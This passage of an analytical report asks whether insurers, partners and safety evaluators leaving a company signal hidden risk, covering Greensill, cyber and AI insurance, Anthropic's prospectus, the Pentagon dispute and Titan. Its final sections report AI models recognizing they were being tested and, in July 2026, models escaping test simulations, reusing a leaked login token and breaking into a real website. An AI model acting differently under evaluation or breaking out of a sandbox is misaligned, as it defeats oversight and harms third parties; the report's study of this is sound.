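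The insurers had an obvious motive to allege fraud, because they would owe nothing on a void policy. Investors and the German bank were claiming about A$7 billion in total, according to Thawley (2025), in *Greensill Bank AG v Insurance Australia Limited (Anti-Anti-Suit Injunction Application)*. But a motive to exaggerate in 2022 doesn't explain why BCC's staff were told to stop all new Greensill business in May 2020, six weeks before Brereton's dismissal. That instruction named one client, so it is better evidence of worry about Greensill than the letter that followed. However, outsiders learned of this internal instruction only through the court case.

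The fraud allegations may never get a full hearing. Insurance Australia's parent company agreed in May 2026 to settle the German bank's claims, which had a face value of about A$4 billion (Insurance Journal's *Insurance Australia Settles in Greensill Federal Court Case* (2026)). In September it agreed to settle Credit Suisse's A$2.8 billion claim, leaving only White Oak's claim of nearly A$170 million (Insurance Journal's *Insurance Australia Group Settles $2B Credit Suisse Lawsuit Over Greensill Collapse* (2026)). Marsh is reportedly paying most of the Credit Suisse settlement (Insurance Business' *Marsh picks up the biggest share of Greensill bill* (2026)).

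### Did the insurer foresee the collapse or cause it?

Lex Greensill blamed the insurer, "whose actions ensured Greensill's collapse". He argued that the pandemic had made customers' defaults more likely, which forced credit insurers to hold more capital or cut cover. If so, the non-renewal reflected conditions in the insurance market and gave no information about his company.

The evidence suggests that general market conditions don't explain BCC's decision not to renew Greensill's insurance. BCC told a UK parliamentary committee that these conditions "were not a significant factor". Sam Woods, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that insurers withdraw because of "the fear of loss" and that he thought this had happened here. Lex Greensill said that other insurers had warned they might not renew but then did. In its final report, the committee said it had found no particularly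 strong evidence that insurance regulation makes downturns worse.

But the non-renewal did trigger the collapse. A source close to Credit Suisse said that losing the cover made the funds harder to value and contributed to the decision to freeze them, according to GTR's *Greensill collapse rooted in insurance dispute, court documents show*. Without money from the funds, Greensill couldn't keep financing its clients, and its lawyers had told the court that some clients would probably become insolvent as a result.

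The insurer's exit was therefore both a warning of Greensill's failure and a cause of it. Marsh had failed to find replacement cover, which suggests that other insurers also disliked the risk, though some may only have been wary of a client that its own insurer was dropping. The unpaid debts behind the A$7 billion of claims suggest that the assets were bad, although some customers may have stopped paying only once Greensill stopped lending to them. Most likely, the business was already weak and the loss of cover determined when it failed.

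The damage in such cases depends on how much else relies on the third party that leaves. Insurance was part of what Greensill sold, so losing it stopped sales. Most companies that lose a policy can buy another at a higher price or bear the risk themselves. An AI developer would be in more danger if its lenders or landlords required certain cover, because losing that cover could cut off its money even if its models were safe. An outsider who hears that an insurer has dropped a developer should therefore ask which contracts require the policy.

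If investors had read the notice in September 2020, they might have withdrawn their money then, leaving Greensill less time to find another insurer and perhaps bringing its collapse forward. But because the notice was secret, people who bought Greensill's securities over the next six months were exposed to a risk that its insurers had already refused to keep covering.

### What cyber insurers know

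Cyber insurance is more relevant to AI safety than credit insurance is, because weak security makes it easier for thieves to steal a powerful model, which they could then misuse. But underwriters have historically known little about their clients' security.

*Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) covers policies, questionnaires and pricing formulas that insurers filed with US state regulators. The questionnaires asked about technology, procedures and legal compliance but largely neglected the security of a client's suppliers, a common way in for hackers. Many insurers charged a flat rate or based the price on the client's size and industry, and only the more sophisticated ones adjusted it for specific security measures. An insurer that ignores a client's security when setting the price is unlikely to refuse renewal because of it.

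Woods and Moore, in *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?*, reached a similar conclusion. In a passage quoted in Schneier's *On Cybersecurity Insurance*, they described cyber insurance as "a weak form of governance" in which insurers rarely write basic security procedures into contracts and offer discounts too small to change much. They also noted that insurers pay for help after an attack, which suggests that insurers expect more from a good response than from prevention, and warned that security scores may reflect what is easy to measure instead of what is important.

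Competition had made the problem worse. According to Woods's *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance*, applicants and brokers spent about two decades seeking out the underwriters with the lowest prices and standards, which kept better-informed insurers from using what they knew. When a careful insurer drops a badly protected client in such a market, a careless one insures it within weeks, and outsiders see no sign that it was dropped.

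Insurers also tend to check a client's answers only after a claim, as Travelers did with International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois. ICS had stated in its application that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. In May 2022, weeks after the policy began, hackers attacked ICS with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Travelers investigated and alleged that ICS had used multi-factor authentication only to protect its firewall, not its servers and other systems. Travelers sued in July to cancel the policy from the start, and ICS agreed to the cancellation within about two months.

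Travelers left ICS because of the attack, so its exit could not have warned anyone about it. The cyber insurance policy was no more informative before the attack, because anyone it reassured was relying on ICS's own description of its security. Tokio Marine did something similar on a much larger scale when it declared Greensill's policies void a year after Greensill collapsed.

### Do security measures predict claims?

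Some security practices do help predict whether a company will have a cyber incident, but most of the figures come from companies that sell insurance or security ratings. In *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), Marsh McLennan, the parent company of Greensill's broker, compared its clients' answers to security questionnaires with their cyber claims. It found that companies that "hardened" their systems, for example by removing unneeded software and settings, were almost six times less likely to have an incident than companies that did not. Companies that used multi-factor authentication thoroughly were only about 1.4 times less likely to suffer a successful attack.

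Marsh McLennan sells cyber insurance and security advice, so it had an interest in finding that good security works. The clients also answered the questions themselves, and those who harden their systems are probably careful in many other ways. Multi-factor authentication may be a poor predictor partly because insurers had come to demand it. If nearly every applicant claims to have it, the answer no longer separates good clients from bad.

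SecurityScorecard, which sells security grades based on external scans of companies' systems, advertises that companies it grades F are 13.8 times as likely to suffer a breach as those it grades A. That figure compares the two ends of the scale, so the difference between a B and a C must be much smaller.

The best academic result comes from *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015), in which Liu, Sarabi and colleagues trained a model using only data that anyone can measure from the internet. The data covered 258 features of companies' networks, such as badly configured servers and signs of malicious traffic. The model correctly flagged 90% of the organisations that later had an incident and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. US government grants helped fund the research, though some of the researchers had ties to QuadMetrics, a company selling such predictions.

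These rates give a likelihood ratio of 9, far above the 2.8 for auditor changes. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 companies have a serious incident in a year. The model would flag 18 of them and 98 of the other 980, so about 16% of flagged companies would have an incident, compared with 2% of all companies. The ratio may be lower today because attackers' methods have changed a great deal since 2015.

None of this makes an insurer's exit nine times as likely before an incident. An underwriter who sees a bad scan would often raise the price or require the client to fix the fault. Anyone can buy a similar scan, so an exit based on one gives a well-informed outsider no new information. A non-renewal adds information only when it reflects something the scan can't show, such as an unreported breach or evasive answers from the security staff.

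### When insurers drop everyone

Between 2020 and 2022, insurers cut back cyber cover, even for clients with good security, because ransomware had become so expensive. The rating agency Fitch calculated that US insurers' direct losses on standalone cyber policies rose to 73% of premiums in 2020, from an average of 42% over the previous five years. Marsh's price index showed that US cyber insurance prices were 130% higher in the last quarter of 2021 than a year earlier. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2021 that insurers had cut limits for whole sectors, such as health care and education, and Reuters reported that November that some had halved the cover they offered.

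A hospital that lost its cyber insurance policy in 2021 may have had poor security, or its insurer may have stopped covering hospitals. Suppose that in a normal year insurers drop 8% of clients that are heading for a serious incident and 2% of the rest, a likelihood ratio of 4. If insurers then drop a further 10% of each group because they are worried about ransomware, the rates become 18% and 12%, and the ratio falls to 1.5. If 5% of clients are heading for a serious incident, a non-renewal would raise the estimated risk to about 17% in the normal year but only to about 7% in the year with the extra non-renewals.

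As insurers retreated, they also began asking harder questions about security, and Woods argues that ransomware created an opportunity for those able to price the risk accurately. A non-renewal since then may carry more information than one from the years before, when insurers were careless. But prices were falling again by 2023, too quickly for better security to be the whole explanation. Competition and the amount of money available to insure cyber risk clearly affect prices too.

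An outsider can partly correct for this by looking at similar companies. A non-renewal deserves more weight if competitors renewed on ordinary terms, and says little about any one company if insurers dropped most of them in the same months. Greensill's non-renewal would have counted as a warning by this test, because other firms in its business could still get credit insurance. The comparison will be harder for AI developers, because there are few of them and insurers have begun excluding AI risks more generally.

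### Insurers that price risk but don't watch it

Insurers that cover company directors seem to know more about their clients, but they do little to correct the problems they find. This insurance pays the legal costs and settlements when shareholders sue a company's directors and officers. For *Predicting Corporate Governance Risk* (2007), the law professors Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed underwriters, brokers and others in the business. They found that underwriters look beyond the accounts to a company's culture and its managers' character, and try to charge riskier companies more.

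In *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (2007), Baker and Griffith found that the same insurers did almost nothing to monitor a company once they had insured it, and seldom required changes in how its board worked. Managers choose the policy and value their freedom, so an insurer that insisted on supervising them would lose business to one that didn't. An insurer may therefore miss a problem that develops during the year, so its decision to renew is weak evidence that the company has no new problems.

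Because these insurers respond to risk mainly by adjusting their prices, a rise in the premium could be an earlier and better warning than an exit. In a previous article, Griffith proposed that the SEC require listed companies to publish what they pay for this insurance and how much cover they buy, so that investors could learn from the underwriters' judgment. This would help outsiders assess the risk of shareholder lawsuits against a listed developer such as Anthropic. But the premium would reflect the safety of the developer's models only where underwriters thought an accident likely to lead to a lawsuit.

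## What does insurers' retreat from AI say about any one developer?

When ransomware became expensive, cyber insurers cut cover for well-protected and badly protected clients alike. In 2025 insurers began doing something similar with AI. They fear lawsuits over copyright, defamation, injury and much else, so their retreat mainly reflects legal risk. It is relevant to the safety of AI systems only where the victims of an accident could sue, and to a developer's finances only if the developer has to pay damages large enough to weaken them.

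### Exclusions for everybody

Insurers wrote most of today's company policies before generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) was common, and the usual view is that these policies cover it. Many insurers now want the option to exclude it, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for US insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI in 2025. Its exclusion for commercial general liability, the ordinary policy for injury or damage to other people, took effect on January 1, 2026. More than 60 insurers filed AI exclusions that year. On April 23, The Information reported that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage.

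Some exclusions are worded very broadly. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a policyholder could lose cover merely because somebody alleged that AI was involved. Other insurers still cover AI losses but cap them at a small fraction of the policy's limit.

The 80% figure is easy to misread because approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but does not require it to. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use its own. Approval is also not a finding that AI is dangerous, because state regulators check that insurers are solvent and treat consumers fairly, and generally let them choose which risks to cover.

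The exclusions also mostly affect companies that use AI rather than companies that develop it. When a bakery loses cover for its chatbot, outsiders learn nothing about the company that trained the model. Large developers negotiate their own cover through brokers, so the standard exclusions may not appear in their policies.

### Why insurers refuse a whole class of risk

Insurers are retreating from AI despite demand for cover. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, surveyed 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries. More than 90% wanted cover designed for AI, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it.

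Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at Swiss Re, set out in 1982. In October 2025 the Geneva Association applied them to generative AI, which failed three, met one and did poorly on the other five. Two of the failures were on the largest possible loss and on unequal information between insurer and client. CSIS describes the third inconsistently, as loss frequency in one passage and average loss in another. Insurers have too few claims records to estimate either.

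The largest possible loss is a problem because insurance depends on losses not all happening at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. It expects to pay $100 million a year, and if the losses are independent it will hardly ever pay more than $130 million. But if all 10,000 use the same AI model, one defect could hit them all together. The insurer's average payout is still $100 million a year, but it now comes from a 1% chance of paying $10 billion. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers couldn't afford one provider's mistake turning into "1,000 or 10,000 losses".

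An insurer could refuse to cover harm from a model because the model is popular, even if it is the safest one available.

The size of a typical loss is hard to estimate too. CSIS lists an Air Canada chatbot's error that cost 812 Canadian dollars, a $25 million deepfake fraud against the engineering firm Arup, and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement by Anthropic. It attributes all three to AI generating false content, which is wrong at least for the copyright case, so the list mixes different kinds of loss and exaggerates how unpredictable any one kind is. Past claims are also a poor guide to how frequent future ones will be, because the number of US lawsuits involving generative AI grew 137% between 2024 and 2025.

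Unequal information matters most for outsiders trying to compare developers. In 2025 the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the London market, surveyed 144 market participants and concluded that insurers are "remote to insureds' use of AI" and don't always know whether a client uses it.

Suppose a careful developer can expect $5 million of claims a year and a careless one $45 million, and an insurer can't tell them apart. If it charges both the average, $25 million, the careful developer will probably refuse to pay five times its expected claims. The careless one will accept, and the insurer will lose about $20 million a year. If the insurer raises its price to $45 million, only a bad risk will be willing to pay. Economists call this adverse selection, and an insurer that expects it may cover neither developer. A developer without insurance may therefore be a careful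 one that was refused cover or thought the price unfair.

An exclusion that applies to every developer is equally common among careful and careless ones, so its likelihood ratio is 1. At most, it might slightly raise the estimated risk for the whole industry.

### What cover do OpenAI and Anthropic have?

OpenAI had insurance of up to $300 million for new AI risks, according to an October 2025 Financial Times report that CSIS cites. That is little for its size, since a Fortune 500 company can buy billions of dollars of property insurance. OpenAI faces copyright claims from the New York Times and a group of authors, and a suit by the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT.

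Kalinich, whose firm arranged the cover, said insurers did not yet have enough capacity, meaning capital they were willing to risk, for developers of advanced models. A broker has some interest in blaming the market instead of the client. But if Kalinich is right, the low limit reflects a shortage that affects every developer, and it would be evidence about OpenAI only if insurers had offered its rivals much more.

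In July 2026, a judge approved Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which is five times OpenAI's reported insurance limit (Claims Journal, *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit*, 2026). According to CSIS, Anthropic agreed to pay it from its own balance sheet. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reported that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover the settlement, which leaves open whether insurers paid part of it. An insurer that raised Anthropic's premium afterwards would have been reacting to public news.

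In the share prospectus it filed in October 2026, Anthropic told investors that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). According to EconoTimes, it also doubted that the insurance industry could cover a severe incident, and described dangers such as hostile use, weapons, and AI that replicates or operates autonomously.

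Liberty's head of cyber insurance called Anthropic's IPO warning about AI catastrophe risk "a signal", according to Sellers (2026). It is a weak signal for comparing developers, because companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from shareholders who might later complain that they weren't warned, and any developer of advanced models could have written the same thing. Mowshowitz called such filings mostly repetitive boilerplate and thought Anthropic had played down the danger.

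Anthropic also disclosed that insuring its directors was becoming more expensive, and that it had given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without limit. Directors' insurance normally becomes more expensive when a company lists, because public shareholders can sue if the share price falls. Underwriters may also have trouble finding a company to compare with Anthropic. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a "novel" structure in which a trust elects most of the board and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. The rise in Anthropic's insurance costs would be a stronger warning sign if it were much larger than at other newly listed technology companies.

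Changes in the wording of Anthropic's insurance warning may eventually be more useful than the warning itself. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, was the third revision of its prospectus in about three weeks. As a listed company, it must now publish its main risks every year. If a future report replaced "may not provide sufficient coverage" with a statement that a particular insurer had declined to renew, outsiders would learn something about Anthropic that the current warning leaves out.

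### Developers that insure themselves

A company that can't buy enough insurance, or thinks it too expensive, can self-insure, meaning it pays for losses out of its own funds. Some companies do this through a captive, a subsidiary that collects premiums from its parent and pays the parent's claims. Captives often pass part of the risk to reinsurers, which are companies that insure insurers.

OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored using captive insurers, which are owned by the companies they insure. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used them for some cyber and platform risks since the 2010s, so a developer that sets one up is following ordinary practice for large technology companies.

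Going without insurance can also be a sensible financial choice. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, and its copyright settlement cost about 1% of that. A policy like OpenAI's would have paid at most $300 million, or roughly 0.2% of Anthropic's money, and a company that rich might reasonably decide not to buy one.

A captive insurer removes the signal. Its parent owns and funds it, so it has no independent reason to refuse cover, however careless the parent becomes. Outsiders will never see it decline to renew, and its renewals shouldn't reassure them.

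Reinsurers can partly restore the signal, because a reinsurer that covers a captive is an outside company with its own money at stake. If it declined to renew, the reason might be something it knew about the developer. But the public is even less likely to hear about a captive's reinsurance contract than about an ordinary policy.

A switch from outside insurance to a captive is hard to interpret. Insurers may have refused to renew because of something they found, or the developer may have decided they were overcharging it for a risk it knew to be low. The careful developer in the earlier example would have good reason to switch.

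### What would be informative?

Evidence about one developer has to come from insurers treating it differently from its rivals.

| Event | Why it could be a warning | Ordinary explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| One developer loses cover that its rivals keep | General caution about AI can't explain it | The developer chose to self-insure, or has many more users |
| One developer pays much more for similar cover | Underwriters expect more claims from it | It is larger, or its policy covers more kinds of loss |
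| An insurer adds a condition to one developer's policy | The insurer has a specific worry | The insurer is adding the condition for all its clients |
| Insurers exclude one developer's models from its customers' policies | Customers' claims may have revealed a fault | So many customers use the models that one defect would cause too many claims |

A price gap is the easiest of these to turn into numbers. Suppose two developers each buy $100 million of cover, one for $2 million a year and the other for $6 million. If the insurer expects to pay out half of what it collects, it expects claims of $1 million from the first and $3 million from the second. It therefore puts the chance of a claim for the full $100 million at about 1% for the first and 3% for the second. But if the second developer also has three times as many users, the gap may reflect only its size.

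Prices can also rank developers wrongly on safety, because an insurer pays nothing beyond the policy's limit. Suppose one developer has a 10% chance a year of a $50 million copyright judgment, and another has a 1% chance a year of causing a $100 billion disaster. With a limit of $50 million, the insurer expects to pay $5 million a year for the first developer and $0.5 million for the second. It would charge the second about a tenth as much, although the expected harm from that developer is $1 billion a year. The lower the limit, the more the price reflects ordinary lawsuits.

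The conditions insurers attach to cover could reveal more about a developer's safety than the prices they charge. For example, after models from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their tests in July 2026, an insurer could have made cover conditional on better isolation of test systems. Applying that condition only to OpenAI would have suggested that the insurer thought OpenAI's controls were worse than Anthropic's.

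The insurers of a developer's customers may have better evidence about the developer than its own insurer does. OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to the fees paid over the previous twelve months, and Anthropic's are comparable. Both companies cover intellectual property claims against customers, but customers and their insurers bear most other losses. If those insurers excluded one developer's models and still covered its rivals', they could be basing that decision on claims from thousands of companies. The exclusions that CSIS describes apply to AI in general, not to particular developers.

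Outsiders might learn of changes to a developer's insurance late, as investors in Greensill's securities did. Business customers may find out sooner, since many refuse to work with a supplier that can't prove it has the relevant insurance. CSIS thinks the next round of renewals could be the first in which AI exclusions are normal, which would make those renewals harder to interpret.

### Do specialist AI insurers look closely enough?

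A few insurers, including CFC, Munich Re, Armilla AI, Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, are instead offering cover specifically for AI. If they examined developers thoroughly, their refusal to cover one could provide information about that developer that the general retreat doesn't.

Some insurers ask more than others. Beazley's underwriters ask structured questions about how a client governs its use of AI, though the answers come from the client, as they do in cyber insurance. Munich Re went further and evaluated an AI tool for screening mortgage applications before insuring its performance. A refusal after such an evaluation would be real evidence against the tool.

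The same method would work much less well on a general-purpose model. An insurer can test a mortgage tool on old loans and check which borrowers repaid, but it can't list everything people might do with a model such as Claude or ChatGPT. Rare failures are also hard to find by testing. If an insurer runs 10,000 tests and sees no failure, it can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. A model that handles a billion requests a day could still fail up to 300,000 times daily at that rate.

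Specialist insurers also have little money to spend on testing. They cover at most $25 million to $50 million per client, so a developer would need 6 to 12 such policies to match OpenAI's reported cover. A $50 million policy priced at 4% of its limit would bring in $2 million a year, and the insurer could spend only part of that on testing the client. So for now, a specialist insurer's refusal would probably be better evidence about a narrow tool, or a company that uses AI, than about a developer of advanced models.

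With better information, an insurer's refusal to cover a developer could be more likely to mean that the developer had done badly compared with others. CSIS wants the government to build a database of AI incidents and to license independent organizations to check companies' safety claims. Underwriters could then compare developers using evidence the developers hadn't written themselves. Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent, since it took roughly 20 years to mature and, according to CSIS, never developed checks of this kind.

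Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, has proposed making liability insurance compulsory for AI companies, as it is for nuclear plants. A developer that lost its insurer would then have to find another or stop operating, so the loss would matter far more and be harder to hide. CSIS doubts the nuclear comparison fits, because the US nuclear scheme covers only about a hundred reactors, all under one regulator.

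CSIS prefers a federal backstop, in which the government would cover the largest AI losses, as it already does for nuclear accidents and terrorism. That would probably make insurance easier to buy, but an insurer that doesn't have to pay for a catastrophe has less reason to check whether its client might cause one.

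## What does it mean when a partner or safety evaluator stops working with a developer?

Partners use a developer's products and evaluators try to make its models misbehave, while insurers mostly read the developer's answers to their questions. Partners and evaluators can therefore notice unsafe AI systems that an auditor or insurer would miss. But they can also leave for many reasons unrelated to danger. The evidence about their exits consists of individual cases, which can show how such exits work but aren't enough to estimate a likelihood ratio like those for auditors and directors.

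### What partners learn

| Partner | What it can learn about the developer | Ordinary reasons to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Investor or buyer | Accounts, forecasts and, during a deal, confidential files | Price, a better investment elsewhere |
| Business customer | How well the model does the customer's own tasks | Price, a better rival model |
| Data supplier | What the developer is training its models to do | A takeover, a lost contract |
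| Government customer | How the model performs in secret or high-stakes work | Politics, procurement rules |
| Evaluator | How unreleased models behave, sometimes with safeguards off | Too few staff, a change of focus |

An investor or buyer learns most about a developer through due diligence, the checks made before a deal. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how merging companies often put sensitive files in a "clean room" and let only a separate team read them. A buyer that then walks away may know a lot, but has usually agreed to keep that information confidential.

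Customers see much less. A bank that uses a model to sort complaints learns how often the model sorts them wrongly, but almost nothing about whether it would help somebody build a weapon, because the bank never tests for that. A customer's switch to a rival is therefore weak evidence about safety, and many such switches are mainly a warning about the developer's revenue.

### Scale AI's customers

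Scale AI prepares data that developers use to train their models. In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Within days, Google, Microsoft and xAI were reportedly looking to distance themselves from Scale (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI plans to continue working with Scale AI*). They had not learned of any problem with Scale's work, but were worried that Meta, with its large new stake, might use Scale to see what its rivals were building.

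OpenAI's exit had a different explanation. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, first said that OpenAI would keep working with Scale, but three days after Nolan's article, Metz's (2025) *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* reported that OpenAI was cutting ties. Scale had supplied only a small part of what OpenAI needed, and according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Begins ‘Phasing Out’ Scale AI, but It’s Not Because of Meta*, Meta's deal with Scale had not influenced the decision. So even exits from the same company in the same week may not share a cause.

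Scale laid off hundreds of people after the exits. The loss of customers was probably part of the reason, so the exits look more like a cause of the trouble than an early sign of it. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment* also described a lapse in data protection that left some of Scale's files open to editing, but anyone who had read the exits as a warning about Scale's security would have been right by luck.

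### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic in 2026 followed a dispute over the developer's own safety limits. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited the use of its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the court's opinion, gives the sequence:

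| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Secretary of War Pete Hegseth tells the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts |
| February 24 | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept such a term |
| February 26 | Anthropic refuses |
| March 3 | Hegseth determines that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems is a significant supply chain risk |
| March 6 | The Pentagon orders the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days |
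| September 25 | A federal appeals court in Washington upholds the exclusion by two votes to one |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a national security risk. It accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself the risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. A military that relies on a tool has reason to care whether the supplier can alter or restrict it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic replied that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the legally required notice and chance to respond.

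The courts disagree. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Morse (2026) wrote on November 20, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the full appeals court would probably rehear the case, because it had overturned similar pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

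The Pentagon's exit is evidence of legal and financial trouble at Anthropic, which lost a large customer and became party to a lawsuit. It is poor evidence that Claude is unsafe. The Pentagon left because Anthropic would not remove two restrictions, so a forecaster who counts every lost customer as a warning would mark a developer down for keeping a safety limit. The same dispute led Caitlin Kalinowski, a manager at OpenAI, to resign after OpenAI took the work that Anthropic had refused.

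### The Titan submersible

OceanGate, a US company, took paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic* in a submersible called Titan. On June 18, 2023, Titan imploded, killing all five people aboard, including OceanGate's chief executive, Stockton Rush. After a two-year investigation, the U.S. Coast Guard found the deaths preventable and blamed them mainly on the way OceanGate had designed, certified, maintained and inspected Titan (*Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible*, 2025). Rush had ignored repeated warnings, according to *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight* (Deliso, 2025).

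Several of those warnings came from people who left or lost their jobs. David Lochridge, the director of marine operations, wrote an inspection report in January 2018 that listed safety problems, including the lack of a proper scan of the carbon-fibre hull, and OceanGate fired him. Rob McCallum, an expedition leader who had advised the company, withdrew after Rush refused to have Titan classed, meaning inspected and approved by an independent body against published standards. McCallum then warned Rush in writing that he was putting himself and his clients in danger. Tony Nissen, the engineering director, lost his job in 2019 and later testified that he had refused to dive in Titan.

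McCallum's exit is the best signal of the three because he chose to leave and gave up work by doing so. The dismissals are better evidence of how OceanGate treated bad news. The Coast Guard found that the company had used firings and the threat of firing to discourage staff from raising safety concerns.

The people who left had warned about Titan's first hull, which OceanGate scrapped after it cracked. The replacement hull was the one that imploded, so they did not predict the exact failure. But they had seen that OceanGate avoided independent checks, and the company treated the second hull much as it had treated the first. An exit can be a good warning about a company's habits even when the people leaving are wrong about the particular fault.

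The lead time was also very long, since Lochridge left nearly five and a half years before the implosion. His departure would have counted as a false positive in a study that covered only the following 12 months, as the research on company directors did.

Passengers could have learned much of this without knowing about any exit, because OceanGate published a post in 2019 explaining why Titan was not classed. Titan, like Super Micro, is well known because things went wrong, so its case can't show how often such exits are a warning.

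### How evaluators get access

No law required Titan's builder to submit to independent inspection, and AI developers mostly choose their own inspectors too. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had worked with the US and UK government institutes and three private groups: METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, now called Irregular. METR measures how much work models can do on their own, Apollo mainly tests for deception, and Irregular tests hacking skills. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading developers, describes outside assessments as something its members use "where appropriate", so a member that skips one has broken no promise to the Forum.

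Most evaluators get the same access as ordinary users, according to Brundage and colleagues. A few receive unreleased models, versions with the safeguards removed, or the chain of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem before answering). They rarely or never see training data or a model's internal workings. Pre-release access seldom begins more than a few weeks before launch, and many evaluators have only days. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut testing time for its own staff and outside groups from months to days.

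Government institutes also depend on developers' cooperation. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) explains that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) could read the full chain of thought of Anthropic's models but not of OpenAI's GPT-5. Limiting access in this way is a kind of partial refusal, and an outsider who watches only for complete exits would miss it.

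### Who decides what the public reads

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with evaluators. Evaluators must sign a confidentiality agreement and get OpenAI's written approval before they publish anything. The contract terms are confidential too. OpenAI offers to pay its evaluators, although some decline, and no payment depends on the results.

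One definition in these contracts treats whatever an evaluator finds by using a model that the public can't yet use as confidential. The restriction loosens once OpenAI releases that version. If OpenAI decides the model is too dangerous to release, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra, the restriction stays, and an evaluator bound by such terms would need permission to describe its findings. The worst results are therefore the most likely to remain secret, at least for a while. Another excerpt lets confidentiality lapse after two years, except for trade secrets.

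METR disclosed in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. This requirement does not mean OpenAI changed METR's conclusions. After the GPT-5 evaluation, Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. He wrote that none of them affected METR's conclusions or tone. METR's openness is reassuring about METR, but readers still can't judge for themselves how important the missing passages were.

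### Tests that stopped

Evaluators have stopped work in at least three documented cases in 2026, each time over the testing itself. There seems to be no public case of an evaluator resigning from a developer in protest, as Ernst & Young did from Super Micro.

Apollo tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February. Apollo found no serious misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but declined to give a formal assessment because the model so often recognized that it was being tested. Anthropic disclosed this in its *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its risks. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic had treated a serious warning as a minor detail.

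The essay is right that the result matters, but the result does not show that Claude Opus 4.6 was dangerous. A model that behaves well only because it has noticed a test would produce the same results as one that would behave well anyway. Apollo's withdrawal therefore removes one source of reassurance without changing the estimated risk. The same problem applies to other developers, whose models may also notice when they are being tested.

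The other two cases happened in July, and OpenAI (2026) described both in August. AISI had been running simulated cyberattacks with live internet access, so that the models could download tools as a real attacker would. On July 28 its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and AISI stopped the tests and contained the activity within about an hour. It later identified 19 events in which models went beyond the simulation. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which, for example, reused a login token that another developer's model had left in public view. The other 17 involved that developer's models.

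Irregular had meant to run its tests offline but misconfigured them. In one exercise, the fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website, and an OpenAI model that had been told it had no internet access broke into the real site. Irregular paused the tests and informed the people affected.

In both cases the evaluator stopped because its own precautions had failed. AISI had not told the models how they could use the open internet, and Irregular had connected them to it by mistake. The incidents are still some evidence that the models are dangerous, because weaker models would have done less after the same mistakes. But they are poor evidence for ranking developers. The count of 17 to 2 against the unnamed developer can't be converted to rates, because OpenAI did not say how many runs each company's models had made.

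OpenAI said it would review how it arranges outside tests, including when to allow internet access or weaker safeguards. A developer could reasonably respond to such incidents by testing with fewer partners. To an outsider, that would look the same as an attempt to avoid scrutiny.

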